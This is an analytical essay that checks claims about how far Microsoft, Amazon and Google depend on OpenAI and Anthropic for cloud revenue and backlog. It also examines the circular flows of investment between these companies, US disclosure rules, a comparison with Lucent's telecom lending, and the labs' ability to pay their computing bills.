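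OpenAI's payments already make up 11.2% of Microsoft Cloud revenue. If "nearly 90%" means at least 88%, all the other frontier model companies together, including Anthropic, paid Microsoft no more than about $1.6 billion. Anthropic has promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure but had barely started by June.

Microsoft said only that Azure's annual revenue had passed $100 billion, which would put OpenAI's share of it at 24% or less. Microsoft's annual report shows that Azure and the company's older server software together brought in $129.4 billion, up $31.0 billion. Azure grew 41% and the server software 1%, so Azure must have grown from about $75 billion to about $106 billion. That makes OpenAI's share 23%, or 19% if Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's sales outside Azure.

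Losing 7% of its revenue would hurt Microsoft but not endanger it. Whether its new data centers will earn back their cost depends much more on the 70%, because Microsoft is building many of them for AI. Hood's 90% is a poor guide to either risk because it combines a business that needs hundreds of billions of dollars of new equipment with office software that needs comparatively little.

In May, Wells Fargo estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic made up 23% of Azure's revenue, or about $24 billion. In July, Microsoft reported $24.1 billion from OpenAI alone in its annual report. The estimate was very close and, if anything, slightly low, since it was meant to include Anthropic.

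### The October results

Microsoft changed its financial reporting in October. Its *FY27 Q1* results, for July to September 2026, combine its three divisions into two, with Azure and Microsoft 365 both in a division called Agents and Infra. Microsoft also began reporting Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars, having previously given only its growth rate. Azure's revenue was $33.17 billion, up 48%, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

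The new revenue figure lets investors measure Azure's dependence on OpenAI better than before. But Microsoft no longer separately reports the costs and operating income of Intelligent Cloud, the division that consisted largely of Azure. Those results are now part of a larger total that includes Microsoft's very profitable office software, so investors will find it harder to tell whether Azure's margins are shrinking.

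Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI has grown. In *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, Bishop (2026) found in the quarterly filing that OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue during the quarter. That is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface computers. It is 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, 16% of Microsoft Cloud revenue and 30% of Azure revenue. Hood's "nearly 90%" would no longer be true, since customers other than OpenAI provided only 84% of cloud revenue.

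The result matches another Wells Fargo estimate, reported in Zitron's essay, that OpenAI would spend slightly under $10 billion that quarter. Wells Fargo also expects the two labs to provide 35% of Azure's revenue in the year to June 2027, and OpenAI alone already provides most of that share.

OpenAI's unpaid bills to Microsoft rose from $6.0 billion to $7.2 billion over the same three months, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German news report that takes its details of the filing from TechCrunch. At $10 billion a quarter, $7.2 billion is about 66 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days, so OpenAI does not appear to be far behind.

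The labs make up an even larger part of what customers have promised to buy. A company's *backlog*, formally its remaining performance obligations, is revenue that is under contract but not yet earned. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 84% in the year to June, to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI now accounts for $217 billion of the backlog, or about a third, and more if it was already part of the backlog a year earlier. Zitron puts the two labs' share of Amazon's $496 billion backlog at $238 billion or more, which is nearly half.

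Hood said all of the growth in Microsoft's backlog between March and June came from customers other than the frontier model companies. The total then slipped to $677 billion by September. OpenAI uses up part of its commitment each quarter, so the total can stay flat even when orders from other customers are healthy. Still, the flat total suggests that the past year's huge jump came from a few contracts that Microsoft will not sign every year.

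### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google had not published a comparable figure for either lab by the time of Zitron's essay, so he used analysts' models. Three of the estimates come from banks, and the fourth line of the table is a sum of UBS figures.

| Company and period | The labs' purchases | All AI revenue | The labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 (Wells Fargo) | about $24 billion | $34.5 billion | 70% |
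| Amazon, 2026 (Barclays) | $23.1 billion | $31.6 billion | 73% |
| Amazon, 2026 (UBS) | $18.3 billion | $30.9 billion | 59% |
| Google, 2026 (from UBS figures) | $35.6 billion | $63.9 billion | 56% |

Ross Sandler of Barclays expects Amazon to earn $14.1 billion from Anthropic and $9 billion from OpenAI in 2026, together 73% of its AI revenue. He expects the labs' share to stay at 73% in 2027 and rise to 75% in 2028. Stephen Ju of UBS forecasts almost the same total AI revenue for Amazon in 2026 but attributes $4.8 billion less of it to the labs. That puts their share at 59%, and he expects it to fall to 55% in 2027. Zitron found Ju's note just before publishing and mentions it in an aside, saying that the numbers "do not meaningfully change my perspective", but Ju's 59% does not support the "more than 70%" in Zitron's headline.

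For Google, Ju estimated the labs' share of revenue from the entire cloud business, including storage and databases. Anthropic accounts for 21% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026 and OpenAI for 7%, a combined 28%. In 2027, Anthropic's share rises to 44% and OpenAI's falls to 5%. Meta, the only other customer Ju named, accounts for 1% in both years.

Zitron concludes from these shares that the labs must provide at least 75% of Google's AI revenue, but UBS's dollar figures imply a smaller share. Ju expects Google to receive $35.6 billion from the labs for computing in 2026 and another $28.3 billion from the models it sells through Vertex. If Google has no other AI revenue, the labs' share is 56%. Elsewhere in the essay, Zitron puts Vertex's annual revenue at $22.5 billion, which would raise the share to 61%. Any AI revenue from other sources would lower it.

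The labs directly buy 60% to 64% of what the three companies together sell as AI in 2026, depending on which bank is right about Amazon. That is close to the 65% forecast for 2027. Even without Zitron's rounding up, this revenue is unusually concentrated for businesses of this size.

### Who counts as the customer when Amazon sells Claude

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the revenue hyperscalers earn by reselling the labs' models through Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry. Amazon and Google pass part of this revenue on to the labs, while Microsoft, according to Zitron, no longer pays OpenAI a share.

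UBS counts Bedrock separately from the labs' purchases and expects it to bring in $12.6 billion in 2026. Barclays leaves only $8.5 billion for all of Amazon's other AI revenue, so it either expects much less from Bedrock or counts some of Bedrock's revenue with the labs. Zitron argues that revenue from reselling the labs' models "absolutely" counts as related to the labs. By his definition, the labs' share of Google's AI revenue would exceed 70% if their models earned about a third of Vertex's revenue, which is plausible. At Amazon, the share could be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%.

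Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they measure different risks. If Anthropic ran out of money, it would stop paying Amazon for computing. A company that uses Claude through Bedrock could still pay its own bill, and Amazon could still sell it a model, perhaps even Claude. Zitron accepts this when he writes that the hyperscalers would keep selling access to models after the labs failed. The narrower count is the right one for his central argument, which is that the labs may be unable to pay. The wider count is more useful for judging the risk that customers would lose interest in AI services if the labs stopped improving their models.

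### Errors in the figures for 2027

OpenAI and Anthropic together are forecast to spend $124 billion or $125 billion at Google and Amazon in 2027. Several articles give one of these figures but disagree about what it measures.

| Forecast for 2027 | Google | Amazon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $76 billion | $25.3 billion | $101.3 billion |
| OpenAI | $8.7 billion | $15 billion | $23.7 billion |
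| Total | $84.7 billion | $40.3 billion | $125 billion |

PPC Land wrongly reports the $125 billion as Google Cloud revenue alone. If that were true, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided 48% of Google Cloud's revenue, Google Cloud would earn about $260 billion in 2027, but analysts expect $174 billion. In one passage of his essay, Zitron wrongly attributes the whole $125 billion to OpenAI's spending, though OpenAI accounts for less than a fifth of it. He uses the number correctly later in the essay.

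The sum is also less reliable than it looks because it combines UBS's percentages for Google with Barclays' figures for Amazon. Amazon and Google each describe themselves as Anthropic's main provider, and Zitron notes that the two banks' analysts seem to disagree about how Anthropic divides its spending. Taking the higher estimate for each company risks counting some money twice. Using UBS's figure for Amazon too lowers the 2026 total from $52.5 billion to $47.7 billion.

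PPC Land also reports that Barclays expects the labs to provide 13% of the revenue of Microsoft's cloud business in 2026 and 18% in 2027. Those percentages almost certainly describe Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Barclays expects the labs to spend $23.1 billion at Amazon in 2026, which is 13% of $178 billion, a figure close to AWS's revenue. For Microsoft's Azure, 13% would be far too low, since OpenAI alone had already provided 23% of its revenue.

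### The labs' share of growth

Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied at least 40% of Azure's growth in the year to June 2026. He infers this from their 23% share of Azure's revenue and Azure's 41% growth rate. Their share of growth matters because investors pay more attention to how fast a cloud business grows than to its size.

Those facts are not enough, because the answer also depends on what the labs spent the year before:

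Labs' share of growth = (labs' spending this year − labs' spending last year) / (Azure's revenue this year − Azure's revenue last year)

The denominator is about $31 billion ($106 billion minus $75 billion). The numerator is unknown because Microsoft has not published OpenAI's figure for the previous year. The table shows what different growth rates would imply for OpenAI alone, counting all of its payments as Azure revenue.

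| Growth in OpenAI's payments | Previous year's payments | Increase | Share of Azure's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, the same as Azure | $17.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 23% |
| 100% | $12.1 billion | $12.1 billion | 39% |
| 123%, the same as Microsoft's AI business | $10.8 billion | $13.3 billion | 43% |
| 200% | $8.0 billion | $16.1 billion | 52% |

Zitron's claim is probably true, although his reasoning has a gap. It is true if OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at least doubled. Microsoft's AI revenue grew 123% in the year to March, and most of that revenue came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's payments are unlikely to have grown much more slowly.

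OpenAI's share of Azure's growth was probably higher in the latest quarter, when Azure's revenue rose by $10.8 billion from a year earlier. OpenAI paid an average of $6.0 billion a quarter in the year to June. If its payments rose through that year, it paid less than the average in the first quarter, so the increase to $10 billion in the latest quarter was more than $4 billion, or at least 37% of Azure's growth. If its payments had been rising at 123% a year, the share was about 52%, in line with the analysts who credited OpenAI with roughly half of Azure's growth in July.

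Without OpenAI, Azure would have grown about 27% in the year to June and 28% in the latest quarter, rather than 41% and 48%, again assuming that OpenAI's payments grew 123%. But a business growing at 27% or 28% is hardly failing, and Azure without OpenAI still brings in more than $90 billion a year.

This makes another of Zitron's figures hard to accept. In the Bloomberg interview, he said that OpenAI produced 69% of the growth in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division in 2025, and that the division would have grown only 8% without it. The division's revenue rose by $18.8 billion in the year to June 2025 and by $31.5 billion in the following year, so the increase for calendar 2025 was probably around $25 billion. If OpenAI provided 69% of that, its payments to Microsoft rose by about $17 billion in 2025. But if those payments were growing at roughly the rate of Microsoft's AI business, they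 totaled only about $16 billion that year. Zitron's figure comes from his reporting on OpenAI's finances, which may include costs that Microsoft does not count as Intelligent Cloud revenue.

Google depends on the labs for its growth much more than Microsoft does. Analysts expect Google Cloud's revenue to rise from $105.9 billion in 2026 to $173.8 billion in 2027. The labs would provide 81% of the increase by UBS's percentages, with nearly all of that coming from Anthropic. Google Cloud would grow 64% with the labs and about 16% without them. That would be a severe slowdown, but other customers would still add more than $12 billion, based on Zitron's sources. Zitron goes further, writing that growth could "potentially stall" without the labs.

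Amazon is the least exposed. If Barclays's percentages apply to AWS, they imply that its revenue will rise by about $46 billion in 2027, with the labs providing $17 billion, or 37%, of the increase. Because Barclays rounded the percentages, the true share could be from about 30% to 50%. The estimate also looks outdated, because it implies that AWS will grow about 26% in 2027, while Andy Jassy now talks of more than 40%. The labs may well account for much of the difference.

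### What companies must disclose about large customers

Zitron accuses all three companies of "blatantly, unashamedly misleading investors" by not revealing how much they depend on the labs. Several American rules are relevant to that accusation.

If a customer accounts for at least 10% of a company's total revenue, the company must disclose the amount and the division that earned it, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Microsoft's annual report states that no customer passed 10% in the last three fiscal years. Amazon has annual revenue of more than $700 billion, so it could earn $70 billion from Anthropic without having to report it under this rule.

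The $24.1 billion figure comes from a different standard, which requires companies to disclose significant dealings with related parties, regardless of the percentage of revenue involved. A related party can be a business in which the company holds a large and influential stake. OpenAI qualifies because Microsoft owns about 25% of it and includes a share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own results.

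This rule supports a stronger complaint against Microsoft than the one Zitron makes. Microsoft treated OpenAI this way in its accounts for the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, yet it did not publish the revenue until July 2026. The amounts were smaller then, and Microsoft may have judged them not significant enough to report. But if OpenAI's payments were about $11 billion in fiscal 2025, they were already around 14% of Azure's revenue, which investors would have wanted to know.

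The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, also expects annual reports to describe a company's dependence on particular customers when that is material to understanding the business. Information is usually considered material if a reasonable investor would probably find it important. Microsoft uses the same test in its insider trading policy, which lists gaining or losing a significant contract with a major customer as an example. By that standard, the labs' spending is material to anyone who values Microsoft or Google by the growth of their cloud businesses. The companies' lawyers would reply that the rule concerns the business as a whole.

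In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors. The omission must make something the company said misleading. Amazon and Google's failure to publish the labs' share would therefore not be enough to break that rule. Zitron would need to point to a particular statement, such as a claim that demand was broad, and show that the omission made it misleading.

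Of the statements Zitron's essay cites, Hood's "nearly 90%" comes closest to being misleading, though that word is too strong. She chose the total that made OpenAI look small, and she did not update the AI run rate, which listeners needed to work out the less flattering percentage. But the statement was accurate, she said which revenue she was describing, and Microsoft published OpenAI's $24.1 billion the same day, so an analyst could have calculated the 7%, the 11% and the 23% that evening.

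Zitron also predicts that the three companies will probably have to "restate revenues" within a year or two. Companies restate their accounts to correct errors. If OpenAI stopped paying in 2027, Microsoft would have to write off unpaid bills, cut its backlog and perhaps reduce the value of its data centers, but the revenue it had already received from OpenAI would stay in its accounts.

The 10% rule may soon force Microsoft and Alphabet to disclose more, without any change in the law. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would bring Microsoft $40 billion in the year to June 2027. Microsoft's total revenue would have to grow by more than 20% to keep that share below 10%. It grew 19% in the latest quarter. If Anthropic spends $76 billion at Google in 2027, as UBS's percentages imply, it will pass the threshold unless Alphabet's revenue exceeds $760 billion. In the summer of 2026, that revenue was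 a little over $400 billion a year. If Anthropic passes the threshold, Alphabet will have to report the amount in its 2027 accounts, due in early 2028.

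## How money invested in the labs returns as cloud revenue

Zitron puts the three hyperscalers' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic at $77 billion and says they let the hyperscalers "feed their revenue to themselves". His total is probably too low. But Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the only one that exceeds what analysts expect the lab to spend with its investor over the next few years. In the other cases, most of the money for that spending has to come from sources other than the investor.

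### How the loop appears in the accounts

Suppose a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the hyperscaler's cloud.

| Step | Where it appears | Effect on reported results |
|---|---|---|
| The hyperscaler buys the shares | Balance sheet: cash falls, investments rise | None on profit or free cash flow |
| The lab signs a contract for computing | Backlog, in a note to the accounts | None yet |
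| The lab uses the computing and pays for it | Cloud revenue, with unpaid bills as receivables | Revenue and free cash flow rise |
| Investors reward the faster growth | Share price, outside the accounts | None, but raising money gets cheaper |
| New investors pay more for the lab's shares | Gain on investments, below operating income | Net income rises, but no cash comes in |

If the computing cost $8 billion to provide, including wear on the machines, the hyperscaler reports a profit of $2 billion. It has its $10 billion back and owns the shares, so in effect it has bought them with computing. That is a good trade if the shares keep their value. If they become worthless, it must write off $10 billion and has lost $8 billion overall, although its cloud business reported a profit throughout.

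The loop also makes free cash flow look better. Free cash flow excludes the purchase of shares but includes the lab's payments, so the same $10 billion is counted only when it returns as cloud revenue. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. In the same period it paid at least $25 billion for shares in the two labs, and $60 billion if Zitron is right about its payments to OpenAI. Including those purchases, the outflow was between $67 billion and $102 billion.

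The share price is the least reliable step. Amazon's shares rallied in the summer because of AWS's growth, according to S&P Global (2026). In October AWS reported its fastest growth in nearly five years, yet Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that investors were worried about Amazon's other businesses and the cash it was using up. Alphabet's shares fell about 10% after it announced that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. A rising share price can help pay for the next round of spending. Alphabet raised about $85 billion by selling shares in June, PPC Land reports.

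### Who has invested what

The companies' announcements mix money they have paid with money they may pay later.

| Investor and lab | Cash paid | Further pledges | What the lab agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $11.7 billion by December 2025 | $1.3 billion | $250 billion of Azure services |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Not published | Up to $5 billion in total | $30 billion of Azure computing |
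| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion, and another $35 billion according to Zitron | None, if Zitron is right | About 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips |
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18 billion | Up to $20 billion announced in April 2026, some of it perhaps already paid | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium chips |
| Google in Anthropic | About $13 billion | Up to $30 billion | Google's chips and cloud computing |

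The figures for Microsoft's payments to OpenAI come from Game Industry Library (2026), a site that summarizes company filings. OpenAI made its $250 billion promise in October 2025, when it renegotiated its partnership with Microsoft, according to dasTECHNO. Amazon listed the labs' commitments to its chips in its first-quarter results.

Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI is the largest item and the least clear. Amazon announced it in February 2026 and made $35 billion of it conditional. Zitron understood the condition to be that OpenAI either went public or reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most work. OpenAI had not gone public by August, but Zitron wrote that month that Amazon had "just" paid the $35 billion.

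Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic includes $8 billion it committed in 2023 and 2024 and $10 billion it paid between April and June 2026. The $10 billion bought non-voting preferred stock, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, a note on Amazon's quarterly filing. Google paid $10 billion in 2026, on top of roughly $3 billion in earlier years.

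Zitron does not break down his $77 billion figure. Microsoft's $11.7 billion and Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI, plus $10 billion from Google and $5 billion from Amazon for Anthropic, add up to $76.7 billion, which is very close. That combination would leave out Google's and Amazon's earlier investments in Anthropic, half of what Amazon paid Anthropic in the spring, and Microsoft's stake in Anthropic. Including them brings the total to between $93 billion and $98 billion. If Amazon has not paid the conditional $35 billion, the total is between $58 billion and $63 billion, and Zitron's figure is too high.

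Bank estimates in Zitron's own essay put the two labs' spending on computing from the three hyperscalers at between $78 billion and $83 billion in about a year. That is roughly as much as the $77 billion he thinks the hyperscalers have ever invested in the labs, so he is wrong to write that the investments are "far outpacing the actual revenue contribution" of the labs.

### Which relationships are circular

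The table shows how circular each relationship is by comparing what the investor has paid with what the lab will probably spend on the investor's cloud. It uses the forecasts in Zitron's essay. For Microsoft, it uses OpenAI's $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026, plus $40 billion for the following year, which assumes spending continues at the latest quarterly rate.

| Investor and lab | Invested | Lab's spending with the investor | Invested as a share of spending |
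|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $44 billion, 2026–28 | 114% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion | $75 billion, 2026–28 | 24% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.7 billion | $64 billion, July 2025–June 2027 | 18% |
| Google and Anthropic | $13 billion | $98 billion, 2026–27 | 13% |

Barclays expects OpenAI's spending at AWS to rise to $20 billion in 2028. If Amazon has paid the full $50 billion, it has given OpenAI enough to cover its AWS spending from 2026 through 2028, with $6 billion left over. On these numbers, Zitron is right that Amazon is handing its customer the money.

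Two facts weaken the comparison a little. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, three months before Amazon announced its investment, so Amazon would have had some of this revenue anyway. OpenAI has since added $100 billion to that contract, which makes Amazon's $50 billion investment only 36% of the combined $138 billion. However, most of the payments would come after 2028, and it is uncertain what OpenAI will be able to pay by then.

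Amazon's $18 billion, by contrast, would cover Anthropic's expected spending at AWS only until early 2027, and Anthropic would have to find the other $57 billion from customers or other investors. Google's case looks similar so far, but if it pays the further $30 billion, its investment will rise to 44% of Anthropic's expected spending over the two years.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is now small next to the $10 billion a quarter that OpenAI pays it. Three and a half months of those payments equal everything Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the end of 2025. Microsoft's larger risk is in the data centers. An executive testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman that the relationship had cost Microsoft more than $100 billion, including the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. Most of the other $87 billion or so went on infrastructure. Microsoft needs $32 of revenue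 a year for every $100 spent to break even, which comes to about $28 billion a year. OpenAI is paying at a rate of $40 billion a year, so the investment looks sound for as long as OpenAI can keep paying, although Microsoft has kept building since the testimony.

Each of these ratios is limited as evidence because money is interchangeable. OpenAI could spend Amazon's $50 billion on Azure and pay AWS with revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, so it is better to consider the three companies together. Their investments of $93 billion to $98 billion equal about a third of the roughly $280 billion that the labs are forecast to spend with them in 2026 and 2027. The hyperscalers' own money could account for a large part of their AI revenue, but well under half.

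Some of these loops involve three companies. When Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure in November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia together pledged to invest $15 billion in Anthropic, including up to $10 billion from Nvidia. Anthropic can spend Nvidia's money on Azure, and Microsoft can spend that revenue on Nvidia's chips. Counting only Microsoft's own investment leaves out the Nvidia money that can become Azure revenue.

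Accounting rules guard against a company inflating its revenue by overpaying for a customer's shares. The company must treat the excess as a discount to the customer and subtract it from revenue. The usual evidence of a fair price is that outside investors paid the same. That evidence is fairly strong for Anthropic, which raised $95 billion in six months. Even if that sum includes $10 billion from Google and $10 billion from Amazon, other investors supplied nearly four-fifths of it.

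### Google's chip sales

Google designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), with the chip company Broadcom. Zitron describes a $35 billion deal in which Google sells TPUs to Anthropic, puts them in a data center it built, and rents them back to Anthropic. Private lenders provide the money, and Broadcom has promised to cover some of the risk. "Google gets to double up on revenue," he said on Bloomberg, according to PPC Land.

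The arrangement makes more sense if a separate company, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money and owns the chips, because Anthropic would hardly agree to buy the chips and also pay full rent for them. Anthropic's rent would then repay the lenders, and Google would collect the sale price and a smaller fee for space and electricity.

In that case Google counts revenue sooner, but doesn't count any of it twice. Suppose Google has a batch of chips. If it rents them out for $3 billion a year, it records $15 billion over five years. If it sells them for $10 billion, it records $10 billion at once and then perhaps $700 million a year for housing them. The sale brings in less in total, but far more in the first year. The lenders also take on much of the risk that Anthropic stops paying. The following year, Google has to sell another $10 billion of chips to keep its chip revenue level.

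Google has a similar arrangement with a company it partly owns. In May it announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, which promised $5 billion to buy 500 megawatts' worth of TPUs and rent out their computing power (Campbell, *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*). The venture, Crux AI, launched in September. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

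*Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Crux AI has a $22 billion loan to buy the chips, which is more than the whole contract, and has asked its banks for up to $29 billion. The chips and Crux AI's contracts with its own customers secure the loan. None of Crux AI's capacity is running yet. The contract is only 3% of Alphabet's backlog, but it matters mainly because the seller owns part of the buyer and the buyer pays with borrowed money.

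### Profit without the gains

The labs' rising valuations have at times added more to the hyperscalers' profits than their cloud businesses have. The table shows the hyperscalers' net income in four quarters, with and without their stakes in the labs. The figures for Alphabet and Amazon cover all their equity investments, including those in other companies. The estimate for Amazon assumes a tax rate of about 23%, the rate implied by Alphabet's results.

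| Quarter | Company | Reported net income | Effect of the stakes, after tax | Net income without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | Microsoft | $38.5 billion | +$7.6 billion | $30.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Amazon | $62.6 billion | about +$41 billion | about $21 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Alphabet | $26.5 billion | −$6.7 billion | $33.2 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Microsoft | $36.6 billion | +$0.2 billion | $36.4 billion |

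Amazon's investment gain roughly tripled its profit for the spring. Alphabet recorded an even larger gain in the same quarter, $99 billion before tax, from SpaceX, Anthropic and other holdings, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report. It is unclear how much of that came from Anthropic, and SpaceX's share is unrelated to the loop.

The gains also distort comparisons with earlier years, sometimes making the companies' results look worse. Alphabet's net income fell 24% in the third quarter. The company lost $8.7 billion before tax on its shareholdings, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier, Xinhua reported. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) puts the after-tax effect at $6.7 billion. Without the gains and losses on shareholdings in both years, net income would have risen about 24%. Amazon's net income slipped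 from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion because the earlier quarter included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Without that gain, its profit would have risen by about half.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses cost it $3.1 billion between July and September 2025. It made $7.6 billion on its OpenAI investment the following quarter, when OpenAI reorganized its ownership. Microsoft reported that its profit grew 60% that quarter, but only 23% excluding OpenAI. By early 2026 the investment had almost no effect on its profit.

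Microsoft publishes adjusted profits that exclude OpenAI but not Anthropic. It separately disclosed a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake between April and June. Microsoft's net income rose 31% in total, and the gain is only about a tenth of what the company earns in a quarter, so PPC Land is wrong to write that the gain lifted net income 31%.

Zitron calls it "deceptive and ridiculous" that accounting rules let companies count such gains as profit. "Deceptive" is unfair, since the companies report the amounts and also publish operating income, which excludes them. In the third quarter, operating income rose 21% at Microsoft, 30% at Alphabet and 61% at Amazon. But operating income still includes the profit on computing that the labs bought with the hyperscalers' money, and no company publishes a figure that excludes that profit.

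### What the backlog is worth

By the end of September the three companies had a combined backlog of about $1.8 trillion. The labs' share is partly an estimate, based mostly on evidence from the summer.

| Company | Backlog, September 2026 | Estimated part from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | At least $217 billion, from OpenAI |
| Amazon | $578 billion | At least $238 billion |
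| Alphabet | $568 billion | About $200 billion |

Amazon's total, which grew by $82 billion in three months, comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call. In those months, Amazon signed new AWS agreements with OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and many others, but it has not said how much each is worth.

Alphabet's figure is calculated from the others. Zitron cites a report by The Information that the labs have promised at least $1 trillion to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the software company Oracle. Subtracting Oracle's share of roughly $320 billion, the sums in the table for Microsoft and Amazon, and Anthropic's $30 billion promise to Azure leaves about $200 billion for Google. An error in any of these numbers would change the result.

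Companies may count only binding contracts as backlog, so it is firmer than a partnership announcement. Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure "up to" 5 gigawatts of chips. At $12 billion a gigawatt per year, the full 5 gigawatts would cost Anthropic $60 billion a year, far more than the $35.8 billion that Barclays expects it to spend at AWS in 2028. The binding contract is probably much smaller. If OpenAI accounts for $138 billion of Amazon's $238 billion backlog from the two labs, Anthropic accounts for about $100 billion. Under Barclays' forecasts, Anthropic will have spent the equivalent of three-quarters of its commitment by the end of 2028, and OpenAI less than a third.

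Anthropic's commitment is safer than OpenAI's because it requires little more spending than analysts already expect, while OpenAI has to keep increasing its spending for years.

A binding contract is worth only what the customer can pay. Microsoft expected to turn 30% of its backlog, or about $203 billion, into revenue within a year, and much of the rest depends on data centers it has yet to finish. Zitron points out that the companies do not publish the terms for canceling or changing these contracts. If a lab ran short of money, the backlog would shrink well before anyone went bankrupt, because the supplier would have good reason to accept smaller or later payments rather than sue. A lawsuit could destroy the supplier's largest customer and the value of its own shares.

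### The comparison with telecom lending

Suppliers often finance their customers, as when carmakers lend to car buyers or aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. This does no harm if the customer earns enough to pay. If businesses pay Anthropic for Claude, and Anthropic uses that income to rent machines from Amazon, the revenue is sound even though Amazon owns part of Anthropic. On this view, the soundness of the revenue depends on how much the labs' own customers pay them, not on who owns shares in the labs.

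The argument is correct but incomplete, because the supplier's money makes it harder to tell how strong demand is. A lab with $50 billion from its supplier can rent more machines than its customers' payments would justify, and the supplier may then build more data centers because its machines are fully rented. Similarly, in the telecom industry around 2000, equipment makers lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. The equipment makers reported strong sales until investors stopped funding the new companies.

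Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000, just over a fifth of its annual revenue. One of those customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 owing Lucent hundreds of millions of dollars. Lucent lost more than $16 billion that financial year, for this and other reasons.

In both cases, the customers need outside money to pay their bills, a few of them account for much of the growth, and the seller loses on both its sales and its investment if they fail.

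Unlike Lucent, which mostly lent money, the hyperscalers mostly buy shares. A borrower that misses a payment can be forced into bankruptcy, but shares have no repayment date. The shares have also made the hyperscalers large gains on paper. Lucent recorded a sale when it delivered the equipment, whereas a cloud company records revenue as the customer uses the machines. It also keeps the machines and can rent them to someone else, but it bears the whole loss if nobody wants them.

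Demand was weaker in the telecom boom than in the AI boom. Telecom companies had put only a small part of their new fiber-optic cable into use, while Amazon's Andy Jassy says customers take AI capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it. That is better evidence of use than the telecom companies had, although some of those customers are paying with money Amazon invested in them.

The hyperscalers are also much richer than Lucent was. Amazon has invested $68 billion in the two labs, assuming it has paid OpenAI in full. That is less than a tenth of Amazon's annual revenue, but 37% of AWS's, a larger proportion than Lucent's.

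Google's chip business resembles Lucent's more closely than the share purchases do. When Google sells chips to a buyer that has borrowed the money, it can record the sale at once, as Lucent did. Rijo reports that Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment, which it may have to pay if their tenants do not. That is about a fifth of Alphabet's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, close to Lucent's proportion. But Alphabet's operating income would cover the full amount in less than eight months, and it would owe that much only if every guarantee were called.

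## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their computing bills

Anthropic earned enough from its customers in the first half of 2026 to cover its computing bills. OpenAI lost $1.50 in the second quarter for every dollar it earned. Zitron wrote in August that both "can literally not afford to pay their bills". He was right about OpenAI but wrong about Anthropic, though Anthropic did not publish the accounts that show this until October. Both labs have promised to buy far more computing than their current sales could pay for, so they must keep growing quickly for years.

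### From revenue to operating profit

A lab earns most of its revenue from subscriptions and from charging businesses for each use of its models. Its main cost in serving those customers is *inference*, running a trained model to answer requests. Gross profit is revenue minus inference and other direct costs, and *gross margin* is gross profit as a share of revenue. The lab pays for staff, sales and the training of new models out of gross profit, and what remains is its operating profit or loss. Net income also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

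Anthropic's projected 2025 figures show how a lab can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a lot of money. Zitron, in *The AI Industry Is Losing*, cites projections by The Information of $4.5 billion in revenue, $2.7 billion in inference costs and $4.1 billion in training costs. On those figures, Anthropic would have a gross profit of $1.8 billion, a 40% margin, but lose $2.3 billion after training costs.

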